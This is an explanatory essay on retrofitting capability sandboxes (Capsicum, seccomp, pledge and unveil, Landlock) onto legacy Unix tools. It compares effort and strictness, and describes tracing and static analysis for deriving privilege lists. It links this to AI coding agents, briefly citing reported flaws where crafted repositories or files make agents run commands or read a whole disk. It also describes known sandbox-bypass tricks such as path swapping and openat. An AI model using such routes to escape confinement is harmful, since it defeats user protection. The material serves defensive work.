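# Lessons from retrofitting capability sandboxes onto legacy software for AI agents

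## Why existing programs hold more access than they use

A sandbox restricts what a running program can do to the rest of the computer. Unix and its descendants, which include Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and OpenBSD, come with hundreds of everyday tools originally written without one. Since about 2010, developers of these systems have retrofitted sandboxes onto some of those tools, so that each program keeps only the access its job requires. People already rely on these programs, so they have to keep working after the change. This experience is relevant to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on somebody's computer, because those commands start with the same excess access as any other Unix program.

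### One file needed, every file in reach

The Unix tool `wc` counts the words in a file. When a user types `wc notes.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) starts a process, a running copy of `wc` with its own memory. The process can compute freely within that memory, but to reach the disk, the network or another process it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. `wc` calls `open` with the string "notes.txt". The kernel looks up the file, checks its permissions against the user account that the process runs under and, if the account qualifies, returns a small number such as 3. This number is a file descriptor, which the process uses to refer to the open file. The process calls `read` on descriptor 3, counts the words, and writes the total to descriptor 1, which the shell had already opened for output. Descriptors can also refer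 to network connections, timers and other things that the kernel manages.

Nothing in this sequence restricts the process to notes.txt. If the code had passed the path of the user's private encryption key, the kernel would have made the same comparison and returned a descriptor, because the same account owns that file. File paths form a global namespace, a set of names that any process can try to use. *Capsicum*, the 2010 paper by Watson, Anderson and colleagues that introduced a sandbox of that name for FreeBSD, lists eleven global namespaces in the FreeBSD kernel, including process numbers and network addresses. `wc` can try any name in any of them, though it needs only one file path.

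Nearly every program has excess authority, meaning access it does not use. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and save a score to one file. On every widely used system of the time, it could also read the player's email and delete anything the player could delete.

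### Ambient authority and capabilities

`wc` opens its file by ambient authority, which is access a process has because of the user it runs as, rather than because someone granted it for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe this authority as "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person at it is entitled to enter. Similarly, the caller of `open` names a file without presenting a credential, and the call either succeeds or fails.

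A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and the operations allowed on it, and a process gets access by holding the token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined it as an "unforgeable ticket". For decades capabilities were used mainly in research operating systems, but Unix file descriptors come close. A process cannot make up a valid descriptor, and it can pass one to another process. However, Watson and colleagues point out that a descriptor opened only for reading still lets its holder change the file's permissions, so it allows more than it appears to.

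*The Structure of Authority* compares two ways of copying a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names as strings. Because a user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all the user's files to do its job. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two descriptors, so `cat` needs nothing else from the file system. On an ordinary Unix system, however, `cat` still runs with as much access as `cp`, because the shell adds the descriptors to a process that can already open any of the user's files. The descriptors limit what `cat` can access only if that ambient authority is removed.

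Linux uses the word "capability" for something else. Traditional Unix has an administrator account, root, whose processes bypass the kernel's permission checks. Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities, which the Linux manual describes on its *capabilities(7)* page. CAP_CHOWN, for example, lets a process change the ownership of files in general and is not a token for any particular file. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so much that, according to the manual page, it could fairly be called "the new root". A copy of `wc` started by an ordinary user normally has none of these powers but can still read every file its user owns, so dividing root's power does not reduce that access. From here on, "capability" means the token.

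### Permissions for people who share a machine

Saltzer and Schroeder's survey also contains the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

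Unix permissions apply this rule to users but hardly at all to programs. According to Anderson's *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, the designers of early general-purpose systems took protection very seriously, but much of that interest was lost as Unix displaced its predecessor Multics. Unix kept a defence against only one threat, users attacking other users, in which Anderson includes accidental damage from buggy software still in development. A file's owner decides who may read or change it, and the kernel enforces that decision. This kept students out of each other's coursework on a university machine in the 1970s. On a single-user laptop, it still protects system files but doesn't keep the user's programs away from the user's data.

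There is also a practical reason for granting permissions to users rather than to individual processes. A file's permission list has to name whoever may use the file, and somebody has to keep the names current. Miller and colleagues observe that this is feasible for people, who come and go slowly, but very awkward for processes, which start and stop all the time. Systems built on such lists therefore treat all of a user's processes as the user.

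Administrators can add a second layer, mandatory access control, which enforces system-wide policies such as keeping top-secret documents from people with only a secret clearance. Watson and colleagues argue that neither layer suits a single application that handles many kinds of information for one user. A web browser, for example, interprets pages, scripts and images from strangers while it has access to everything its user owns.

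Programmers have sometimes used user accounts to limit a program's access. Provos and co-workers split the OpenSSH remote-login server into a small monitor that keeps the power of root, the administrator account, and child processes that run under an account with very little access. Anderson attributes the success to circumstances that few other programs share. The aim was to protect the system and its other users, which is what accounts are for, and the server already ran as root, as a process must to switch accounts. A music player does not run as root, so it would have to be given administrator power before it could give up the user's, which makes little sense as a way to make it safer.

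### A trusted program and a hostile file

Excess access is dangerous mainly because malicious data can make a trusted program do things its developers never intended. Even `wc`, which contains no code for stealing keys, could be made to steal them if it had a suitable bug. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) set out what became the classic threat model. A browser downloads a PostScript document and passes it to a viewer. The document is written to trigger a bug in the viewer, which lets the attacker control the viewer's process with all the privileges of the user's account. Ordinary permissions might keep the attacker out of other people's accounts, but "by then the damage has already been done".

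Their leading example was Ghostscript, an interpreter for PostScript, which is a full programming language. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of C and ran PostScript programs with complete access to the file system. They added that many such viewers came from a time when programmers had only friendly users in mind. The example is still current thirty years later. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) describes a flaw through which crafted files, when processed by common applications, could escape Ghostscript's own sandbox and run commands on servers. A month earlier, the developers of Pillow, a Python image library, had fixed several flaws, some of which let crafted images run commands through Ghostscript, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code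 Execution* (2026).

Small tools are exposed as well. Anderson mentions `file`, which does little more than guess a file's type, and whose parsing code needed security patches in 2014. The programs Watson and colleagues chose to retrofit included `tcpdump`, which prints network traffic, and the compression tool `gzip`. Both had past vulnerabilities in the code that interprets their input.

A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program, but it does not prevent the takeover. In Anderson's example, a compromised word processor may corrupt the documents it was writing, but it should not be able to search the home directory for private keys or credit card details. A process needs a system call to reach anything outside its own memory, so an attacker confined to a few harmless calls can do little harm. A hijacked `wc` could still print a false count, and according to *An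 Overview of Capsicum* (2015), the subverted code inside its sandbox can also waste processor time and memory.

Alhindi and Hallett (2025) argue in *Playing in the Sandbox* that sandboxing would have limited xz, the widely used compression library found to contain a backdoor, to the functions it needs. This seems hasty, because sandbox restrictions usually apply to a process, and a library runs inside whichever process loads it. The xz backdoor ran inside the remote-login server, so it had that server's access. A tight sandbox on the `xz` command would have made no difference.

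### Restrictions inside the program or around it

In self-sandboxing, a program restricts itself through calls that its developers add to the source code. Capsicum on FreeBSD, seccomp and Landlock on Linux, and pledge and unveil on OpenBSD provide such calls. In external confinement, whatever launches the program imposes the restriction without changing the program's code. Alhindi and Hallett describe external systems such as SELinux and AppArmor as tools mainly for system administrators, who write the policy.

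Goldberg and colleagues wanted to confine programs from the outside, for reasons that still hold. Rewriting every viewer in a simple, secure form was far too much work, and fixing bugs one at a time had not kept up with new ones. They cited the mail server sendmail and its "bug of the month" as evidence. Their prototype, Janus, monitored the system calls of an unmodified program and blocked those that its policy did not allow, so a user could confine a program without anyone's help.

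The drawback is that whoever writes the policy works from outside the program. Typically an administrator watches the program in normal use and permits what it was seen to do. According to *An Overview of Capsicum*, rarely used options then fail, and as new versions appear the policy drifts away from what the program does, usually towards leniency. A developer who works in the source code can better see what the program needs and can also choose when to restrict it. For example, `wc` can open notes.txt with its ambient authority, permanently give up that authority, and only then read the first byte. A policy fixed at launch has to let the program open the file as well as read it.

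Self-sandboxing depends on nothing going wrong before the process makes the call that restricts it. That is a fair assumption under the threat model of 1996, because the attacker has no influence until the process starts to read the hostile file.

### What a retrofit takes for granted

To retrofit a sandbox, a developer finds out what the program uses, changes it to obtain those things early, removes its other access, and fixes whatever breaks. This sounds easy for a small program like `wc`, but larger programs are harder. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) found that developers had to restructure existing code to suit the sandbox. The task is at least well defined, because the developer can read the source code, the same code runs every time, and a list of what the program needs will mostly still be right a month later.

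Miller and colleagues argue in *The Structure of Authority* that nobody can know in advance what authority a program needs, because the answer changes as the program runs and depends on what people ask it to do. For example, nobody can give `cp` its two files before the user has named them. Many Unix tools can work around this because the request arrives on the command line, before any hostile input. The program can open what the user named and then give up the rest of its access.

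That approach is mostly unavailable for a general-purpose agent, an AI model that chooses and runs commands to carry out whatever task a user sets. A developer could retrofit the software that talks to the model and launches the commands, since it is an ordinary program. But the commands run in separate tool processes, by default with the ambient authority of whoever started the agent, which on a developer's machine is extensive. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, reports flaws in the code editor VS Code and the coding agent Codex through which one file could read a developer's whole disk. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes eight flaws involving the configuration files of Git, the version-control tool, that let a code repository received from someone else run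 commands through seven coding agents. Developers can patch flaws like these one by one, but to reduce the underlying access, someone must specify what the commands will need, and neither the agent's developer nor its user knows what the commands will be when the agent starts.

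## Choosing a restriction mechanism

A developer's choice of mechanism depends first on the operating system, because each of the five self-sandboxing mechanisms is specific to one. Alhindi and Hallett point out that no standard covers them, so a program that runs on FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Linux needs a separate sandbox for each. Some mechanisms restrict system calls and others restrict access to files, so the damage a hijacked `wc` could do depends on the mechanism.

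### Capsicum

A process enters Capsicum's sandbox by calling `cap_enter`. The call sets a flag that the process cannot clear and that its child processes inherit. From then on the kernel refuses requests that name something in a global namespace, such as a file path or a network address, but the process keeps the descriptors it already holds. For `wc` on FreeBSD, the change takes only a few lines (the code here and below leaves out the checks for errors):

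```c
int fd = open("notes.txt", O_RDONLY);
cap_rights_t rights;
cap_rights_init(&rights, CAP_READ);
cap_rights_limit(fd, &rights);   /* fd is now good for reading only */
cap_enter();                     /* no more opening files by path */
```

Calling `cap_rights_limit` prevents the holder of a read-only descriptor from changing the file's permissions. In the 2010 design, Watson and colleagues defined about 60 rights that a descriptor can carry, for operations such as reading, writing and seeking. That number was a compromise between the two rights, send and receive, that a pure message-passing system needs and the hundreds of checks that mandatory access control systems make. The kernel checks the rights in `fget`, the function that turns a descriptor number into a reference to the open object. Watson and colleagues added a parameter to `fget` for the rights that the caller requires, so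 that the compiler would catch any kernel code they had forgotten to update.

A program that has to open files after entering the sandbox can keep a descriptor for a directory and open files relative to it. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, then `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` succeeds, but `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` and `openat(4, "/etc/passwd")` both fail. The original design rejected every path containing "..", even one that would have stayed inside the directory. Watson and colleagues had found that two cooperating sandboxes could escape by rearranging the directories during a lookup, and they preferred a simple, overly strict rule to a more complex one that might be exploitable.

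The principle of "no global names" did not settle every case. The `sysctl` call, for example, reads and changes about 3,000 system parameters. Some describe only the calling process, while others reveal the whole machine's network connections. Watson and colleagues marked roughly 30 as safe and blocked the rest.

### seccomp

The original 2005 version of Linux's seccomp allowed a process four system calls: `read`, `write`, `exit` and one for returning from signal handlers. Few programs can do useful work with only these calls. Google's Chromium browser needed over a thousand lines of hand-written assembly to forward other calls to an unrestricted thread.

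In its current form, the developer supplies a filter, which is a small program that the kernel runs before every system call. The filter receives the number of the system call and its raw arguments, and decides what happens. Developers write filters in BPF, a bytecode originally designed for selecting network packets. A BPF program can only jump forwards and has a maximum length, so it always finishes. The libseccomp library generates the bytecode from calls like these, which would suit `wc` once it has opened its file:

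```c
scmp_filter_ctx f = seccomp_init(SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS);
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(read), 1,
                 SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_EQ, 3));    /* read descriptor 3 */
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(write), 1,
                 SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_EQ, 1));    /* write descriptor 1 */
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(exit_group), 0);
seccomp_load(f);
```

A real filter would have to allow several more system calls, because the C library makes some of its own. Without libseccomp, the developer must write the filter's comparisons and jumps by hand and add a check for the processor architecture, because Linux numbers system calls differently on different architectures.

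The filter can compare numbers, such as the 3 above, but it cannot read a path. When a program calls `open("notes.txt", ...)`, it passes a pointer, the memory address where the string begins, and BPF filters cannot follow pointers. Polo (2021) notes in *Comparing sandboxing techniques* that a filter can allow the device-control call `ioctl` only on descriptors 1, 5 and 27, but it cannot block `open` for `/tmp`.

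A seccomp filter can forbid opening files, or allow it only for reading, but it cannot single out a particular file such as notes.txt because, by design, it does not inspect the path string. Anderson describes how attackers could defeat older systems that did. One thread submits a permitted path, and a second thread overwrites the string after the check but before the kernel uses it. Even if the string stays the same, another process can change where the path leads, for instance by altering a symbolic link.

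A developer also has to know which system calls can do the same things. Anderson gives an example of a filter that disallows `open` but allows `openat`, which can open the same files if the program passes it an absolute path. His sample program uses `openat` to create files outside the directory it was supposed to stay in.

### pledge and unveil

An OpenBSD program calls `pledge` with a list of promises, each of which permits a group of related operations. Later calls can drop promises but not add them. OpenBSD's `cat`, for example, calls `pledge` with "stdio rpath", which lets it use descriptors that are already open (`stdio`) and open more files for reading (`rpath`). The *pledge* manual page lists about three dozen such groups.

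Many promises also restrict how a program may use a call. Under `stdio`, a process can call `sendto` only without a destination address, so it can send data over an existing connection but cannot pick a new recipient. The `dns` promise permits network sockets only for name lookups, and it lets the C library read the resolver's configuration file even if the program isn't allowed to open files. OpenBSD's developers can write rules like these because they maintain the kernel and the C library together, whereas Linux kernel developers cannot assume any particular library or file layout.

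For files, however, pledge alone is very coarse. A program that promises `rpath` can read everything its user can read. In his slides *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, the OpenBSD developer Beck admits that a pledged Chrome browser could still "go after my ssh keys". Anderson, who helped develop Capsicum, objected similarly in 2017 to `wpath`, the promise that covers writing, calling such categories "effectively meaningless" for complex applications.

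OpenBSD 6.4 dealt with this by adding unveil. The first call to it hides the entire file system except for the path given, and further calls can reveal more. Two lines would be enough for a server that publishes one directory:

```c
unveil("/var/gemini", "r");         /* only this tree is visible */
pledge("stdio rpath inet", NULL);   /* inet: internet connections */
```

The "r" allows reading, and the other permissions are "w" for writing, "x" for executing and "c" for creating and removing. The second line also prevents further changes to the visible paths, since its list does not include the `unveil` promise. If the process is hijacked and tries to open a private key, it gets the same error as for a file that does not exist. By default, neither restriction carries over to programs the process starts.

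The kernel applies these rules during its own path lookup, so swapping the path string does not help an attacker. It tracks an unveiled directory as an object, not by name, so if someone deletes the directory and creates a new one with the same name, the process cannot see the new one. OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear" and says that unveiling whole directories is often easier. Doing so makes the retrofit less fragile but also exposes files the program does not need.

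### Landlock

Landlock lets Linux programs restrict access by file path, which seccomp cannot do. Salaün, Landlock's main developer, recounts in his paper *Landlock* that the work began in 2016 as an extension of seccomp. The entry point for system calls soon proved to be the wrong place to make decisions about files. The 34th version of the patches went into Linux 5.13 in 2021.

The program first creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of action it covers. It then adds rules that allow some of these actions in particular places, and finally applies the ruleset to itself. The kernel denies every listed action that no rule allows.

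```c
struct landlock_ruleset_attr covered = { .handled_access_fs =
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE };
int rs = landlock_create_ruleset(&covered, sizeof covered, 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr site = {
    .parent_fd = open("/var/gemini", O_PATH),
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE };
landlock_add_rule(rs, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &site, 0);

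prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rs, 0);
```

The rule refers to the directory through a descriptor, and the kernel attaches the rule to the directory itself. When the process later opens a file, the kernel walks from that file up towards the root and looks for a rule that allows the access. A process can apply more rulesets later but can never remove one, and the kernel permits an access only if every ruleset allows it. Files that the process opened before applying a ruleset stay usable.

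This code stops the process from reading files outside one directory tree and from opening any file for writing. The process can still delete its user's files, because the ruleset does not cover deletion. It can also empty them, because Landlock treats truncating a file as a separate action from writing to it. The kernel's user documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), strongly recommends specifying writing and truncation together.

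Landlock allows unlisted actions because a kernel update that automatically denied a new kind of action could break programs that had worked before. It has gained features gradually, including rules for TCP ports in Linux 6.7 and, more recently, rules for UDP ports and for the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's powers. Salaün advises developers to have their programs check which version of Landlock the kernel supports and leave out any features it lacks. The programs can then run on older kernels, but with less confinement.

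Landlock's network rules can limit which ports a process connects to, but not which servers. A process allowed to connect to port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, can send a stolen file to any machine that accepts connections on that port. Landlock also cannot yet restrict some file operations, including `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions.

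### Errors and terminated programs

None of the five mechanisms requires administrator privileges, so they are practical for ordinary tools. On Linux, an unprivileged process must give up the ability to gain privileges by starting other programs before restricting itself. The `prctl` line above does this, and libseccomp does it automatically. Otherwise, a process could run a privileged program under restrictions that program was not written to handle.

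| Mechanism | What the process loses | Finest unit of control | Who can apply it | Result of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Access by name to global namespaces, and chosen operations on open descriptors | One descriptor, with about 60 rights in the 2010 design | Any process, to itself | Error |
| seccomp | System calls that the filter blocks | One system call with particular numeric arguments | Any process, to itself, after giving up privilege gains | Termination, a catchable signal or an error, as the filter specifies |
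| pledge | Operations outside the promised groups | One of about three dozen promises | Any process, to itself | Termination, or an error if the program promised `error` |
| unveil | Access to paths it has not unveiled | One file or directory, with four permissions | Any process, to itself | Error |
| Landlock | Listed actions that no rule allows | One file or directory, with 17 rights, or one port number | Any process, to itself, after giving up privilege gains | Error |

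The last column matters more for old programs than for new ones. An old program may respond to an unexpected error by running code that nobody has tested in years. Polo notes that this can expose bugs, though he also sees advantages in a program that keeps running. The developers of pledge chose to kill the program instead. Beck lists "no subtle behaviour changes" among pledge's aims, and killing the program makes the violation obvious. Pledge also logs the name of the missing promise, whereas developers using a seccomp filter that kills the program have to build their own way to find out why. Programs can be set to receive errors from pledge instead, but Alhindi and Hallett found no OpenBSD package that did this.

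Terminating a program can lose the user's unsaved work if the program attempts a legitimate operation that the developer overlooked. This hardly matters for `wc`, since the user can run it again.

### One program under several mechanisms

The most direct comparison of effort comes from gmid, Polo's small server for Gemini, a protocol for publishing simple pages. Polo sandboxed it on all three systems. Alhindi and Hallett counted 549 lines of code for seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil together, and 28 for Capsicum. Polo remarked that the seccomp code was half as long as the first version of the server.

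These counts measure slightly different work. gmid uses two processes to run scripts, and only the OpenBSD version confines both. The Capsicum figure is low partly because the server already opened its files relative to directory descriptors, so Polo needed to do little more than call `cap_enter` before the main loop. A server that opened files by absolute path would have needed more changes. Still, the gap between seccomp and the other mechanisms is too large for these differences to explain.

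Watson and colleagues made a similar comparison with Chromium in 2010. Their Capsicum sandbox took about 100 lines of code, compared with 11,301 for the Linux sandbox based on the original seccomp and 22,350 for the Windows sandbox, which relied on permissions meant for separate users. Most of the Windows code passed blocked requests to a trusted process, which carried out those it permitted. The researchers were comparing their own system with alternatives, and the 100 lines depended on the work Chromium's developers had already done to divide the browser into processes.

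A sandbox also has to be maintained. DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025) examines this for OpenSSH, which contains separate sandboxes for several operating systems. They all do roughly the same job, limiting a process to communicating over open descriptors and managing its own memory. Based on how often developers changed the files for each sandbox, it concludes that the maintenance burden for seccomp is considerable. It also finds that developers have to read about seven times as much documentation for seccomp as for the OpenBSD and FreeBSD mechanisms.

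The OpenSSH record has some weaknesses as evidence. The site counts changes regardless of size, so a typo fix counts as much as a rewrite. OpenSSH also comes from the OpenBSD project, whose developers know pledge best. And Linux runs on many kinds of processor with several C libraries, so any mechanism that listed individual system calls would probably require some of the extra work.

There is a good technical reason to expect the result, though. Salaün points out that filters can stop working when the kernel, the processor architecture or the C library changes. If a new library version gets a file's size with `newfstatat` instead of `fstat`, a filter that allows only `fstat` will block the new call, even though the program hasn't changed. On OpenBSD, the people who change the library can update the promises at the same time. Alhindi and Hallett counted 69 system calls in the `stdio` promise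 in their 2023 survey. The manual page of May 2026 lists 71, and a program that promises `stdio` can use all the calls on the current list. Landlock avoids the problem differently, because its rules apply to files and ports rather than system calls.

### Finer control and tighter sandboxes

The extra work of seccomp may be worthwhile for a tighter sandbox. The best evidence is `arping`, a tool that checks whether a machine on the local network responds. Its Linux filter allows only 9 system calls and restricts `write`, for example, to the two descriptors used for results and error messages. On OpenBSD, `arping` promises `stdio`, which alone covers 69 calls, and `tty`, which adds control of the terminal. Alhindi and Hallett judge the seccomp version stricter and more secure.

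The filter exposes less of the kernel. If one of the other sixty calls contains a bug, a hijacked `arping` on Linux cannot exploit it, and Salaün says seccomp was designed to protect the kernel. Allowing fewer calls does less to protect the user's data, because most of the calls in `stdio` do things like reading the clock or managing the process's own memory, and neither version lets `arping` open the user's files. The Linux version may be looser in one respect, because its nine permitted calls include `newfstatat`, which can take a path and report the file's size and dates. The filter cannot read the path, so a hijacked `arping` could probably find out which files exist. The two OpenBSD promises do not include a call for looking up arbitrary paths.

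Developers do not always use the precision that seccomp offers. `xwallpaper`, which sets the desktop background, calls pledge twice on OpenBSD, first with six promises and later with `stdio` alone. Its Linux version imitates those two steps with two seccomp filters. According to the comments in the code, the developer listed the system calls that each promise stands for, including all 69 from `stdio`. The resulting sandbox is longer, but Alhindi and Hallett found it no more restrictive than the OpenBSD one.

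This program is not typical. Of the packages that use seccomp, 79% in Fedora and 82% in Debian check arguments as well as call numbers. These percentages are less informative than they look because many packages share source code, and 97 of Debian's are versions of Firefox. Some of the detailed filters are also partly copied, and a copied filter can be very detailed without fitting the program it protects. Alhindi and Hallett found three programs with similar filter code, and Flatpak, a system for distributing applications, took its list of blocked calls from another project, whose list drew on a third.

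Watson and colleagues saw the same thing in Chromium's policy for SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux. SELinux allows very detailed policies, but these are hard to write and maintain. The policy for Chromium put all the browser's sandboxes in one shared category and let them read every file in `/etc`, where the system keeps its configuration. They suggested that extremely fine-grained control might discourage people from using it.

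It also matters what a mechanism can restrict precisely. gmid has to open files while it serves visitors, so its seccomp filter allows `openat`. The filter cannot check the path, so it doesn't stop a hijacked server from opening other files its user can read. The Capsicum version is about a twentieth as long and limits the server to directories it opened in advance. The OpenBSD version limits it to directories made visible with `unveil`. For this server, control over directories is more useful than control over hundreds of individual system calls. On Linux, a developer can now get both by using Landlock to restrict directories and a seccomp filter to reduce how much of the kernel is exposed.

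## Finding out which privileges a program needs

Whichever mechanism developers choose, they have to list what the program may still do, as system calls, promises, paths or descriptors. Many don't know what to include. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reports that most production programs install one overly permissive filter at start-up and rarely tighten it, partly because their developers have limited knowledge of the system calls involved. Developers can find out what a program needs by reading the source code, tracing the program as it runs, using a learning mode that logs what a sandbox would have blocked, or having a tool analyse the code. These methods produce different errors, so it helps to combine them.

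### Reading the source

The source code contains every branch of the program, including error handling that almost never runs, but it doesn't show most of the system calls, because programs make them through libraries. When a C program on Linux opens a log for appending with `fopen("port.log", "a")`, the C library calls `openat` and then `lseek` to move to the end of the file, and neither name appears in the program. Higher-level languages hide much more. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) reports that a Python program that only prints a string triggers hundreds of system calls.

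The problem is smaller with pledge, because a developer can usually tell that a program uses the network without knowing which system calls it makes to do so. Some promises still take expertise. For example, a program with a graphical interface needs the `unix` promise because it relies on Unix sockets, a kind of local connection between processes. In *Functionality-based application confinement*, Schreuders tested a similar idea for external confinement by having people describe a program by what it does. They produced significantly more protective policies this way than with SELinux or AppArmor, although Schreuders had designed the system that performed best.

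### Tracing and learning modes

A tracer records the system calls a running program makes. On Linux, a developer can run the program under `strace` and build an allowlist from the call names it prints. The list includes calls made inside libraries, but it omits any call the program did not make during the trace.

A trace also includes calls that the program may need only at start-up. Before a C program reaches its own first line, the system has to start it with `execve`, open its libraries and map them into memory with `mmap`. The program may never need these calls again, so whether they belong on the list of allowed calls depends on when the sandbox starts. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, Lo and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example from Docker, which runs programs in containers, groups of processes isolated from the rest of the machine. A container whose only program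 printed a message made 24 different system calls, 22 of them from Docker's start-up code. The program itself needed only `write` and `exit`, but the filter had to allow all 24 because Docker installs it before the start-up code has finished. Rossi and colleagues' tool deals with this by letting the developer mark the points where a program enters a new state and recording the calls for each state separately.

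A program may not need even some of the system calls it makes during the main part of its run. The tool in *Loupe* (2023) reruns a program's tests many times, each time refusing one system call or reporting success without carrying it out. For seven popular programs, mostly servers, the test suites did not need 46% of the traced calls on average. The database Redis, for instance, makes a call to get the terminal's width and assumes 80 columns if the call fails. A sandbox could not safely block all of that 46%, though, because tests don't check everything. The web server nginx passed one test script even though it had stopped writing its access log.

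A learning mode is a tracer that checks a program's actions against the sandbox's rules. FreeBSD developers used to have to put a program into Capsicum's sandbox to see its violations, and the program would usually stop at the first one. *Security Sandboxing Using ktrace(1)* describes an extension that logs violations without restricting the program, so one run can produce a long list. The log for the archive tool `unzip` begins with a long series of libraries. The more important entries follow, and they show `unzip` opening the archive, reading the time-zone file (which it loads only this late) and creating files and directories by path. The developer can fix most of these violations by opening the current directory before `cap_enter` and creating everything relative to that descriptor. Since 2024, *ktrace* has also recorded the path, signal number or network address behind each violation.

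The library entries are false alarms, because a real sandbox would start after the libraries had loaded. The log can contain other false alarms, because the program continues past operations the sandbox would have refused and may then do things it would not have done after an error. Like any trace, the log also contains nothing from code that did not run.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it. On common 64-bit PC processors, a program makes a system call with the `syscall` instruction, after putting the call's number in the `rax` register. The tools find every `syscall` instruction and work backwards to see which numbers `rax` could hold at that point. They then build a graph of which functions call which, and keep only the system calls that the program can reach. Without this last step, the list would include almost every system call for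 nearly every program, because nearly every program uses the C library, which contains code for almost all of them.

Most of the excess comes from the graph. Programs often store the address of a function and call it later, and the tool usually cannot determine which function that will be. To be safe, it has to include many candidates and every system call they can reach. Static analysis can also miss calls made by plugins that the program loads as it runs, code that it generates, or other programs that it starts.

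In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) measured both kinds of error with their tool, Chestnut, on 18 programs. Working from source code, Chestnut allowed nginx 105 system calls, of which the tests used 48. It allowed `mutool`, which processes PDF files, 61 calls, of which the tests used 16. The real excess may be smaller than these gaps, because the tests didn't run all the code. In the three programs with reported coverage, they ran between 59% and 77% of the lines. Working from compiled programs alone, Chestnut also missed calls, including 13 that the database `sqlite3` made during its tests. The researchers attributed the omissions to edge cases that their prototype didn't handle, and used tracing to add the missing calls.

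*B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) compared its tool of the same name with Chestnut and an earlier tool, SysFilter, on 557 compiled programs from Debian Linux. Of these, 326 were dynamically linked, meaning they load their libraries when they start.

| Tool | Programs analysed, of 557 | Average calls found | Dynamically linked programs analysed, of 326 | Average calls found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
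| B-Side | 441 | 43 | 214 | 55 |
| Chestnut | 310 | 271 | 306 | 274 |
| SysFilter | 109 | 95 | 108 | 96 |

B-Side produced much shorter lists, but it did not finish within three hours on about a third of the dynamically linked programs. Each tool's average covers only the programs it could handle, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Thévenon and colleagues also found that Chestnut allowed nginx more than 268 calls, whereas Canella and colleagues had reported 106 for their analysis of the compiled program. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on how the tools were set up.

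Thévenon and colleagues looked for missed calls by tracing six well-known programs through their full test suites. B-Side had found every call in the traces, while the other two tools had missed some. This is good evidence, but a call that both tracing and static analysis missed would not show up. Wan and colleagues describe static analysis as an upper bound on what a program does and tracing as a lower bound. In practice, static analysis tools can miss calls, and Thévenon and colleagues do not claim that any of the three tools, including their own, finds every one.

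### Seven developers and one small program

Alhindi and Hallett observed how people use these methods in their 2025 usability study. They gave seven developers who had used seccomp before an hour each to sandbox a 115-line C program. The program checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server accepts connections and writes the result to a log. When the log grows past 200 bytes, the program renames it and starts a new one. The developers could change the code and consult anything they liked, and they explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

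Six of the seven produced a working sandbox. The seventh started with a filter written in raw BPF instructions, copied from an earlier implementation, and spent the rest of the hour trying to understand it. All six sandboxes blocked everything except a list of permitted calls, but Alhindi and Hallett were surprised that the solutions for such a simple program were completely different.

| How the developer arrived at the list | Calls allowed | Times the developer ran the program |
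|---|---|---|
| Matched each traced call to the code | 9 | 9 |
| Read the source first, then checked it against a trace | 11 | 8 |
| Matched each traced call to the code | 11 | 14 |
| Matched traced calls to the code, then added variants for other systems | 22 | 19 |
| Copied the trace and had ChatGPT write the filter | 26 | 20 |
| Copied the trace and wrote the filter by hand | 27 | 30 |

The two developers who copied the trace allowed about 15 calls that the program did not need, among them `mmap` and the call for starting other programs. An attacker who took over the program could have used that call to run anything the user could run, which would have defeated much of the purpose of the sandbox. The developer who wrote the list of 22 had a better reason for its length, which was to make the filter work with other processors and C libraries. That list therefore allowed `fstat` and `fstat64`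 as well as `newfstatat`.

All six developers allowed the nine system calls that the main loop needs, and one allowed nothing else. That developer's list omitted `exit_group`, which the program calls to exit after an error. One of the copied lists omitted it too. The nine-call list also omitted `rt_sigreturn`, which a Linux process calls when it returns from a signal handler. The program was written to log a certain signal and continue, but under this filter the signal would probably have killed it.

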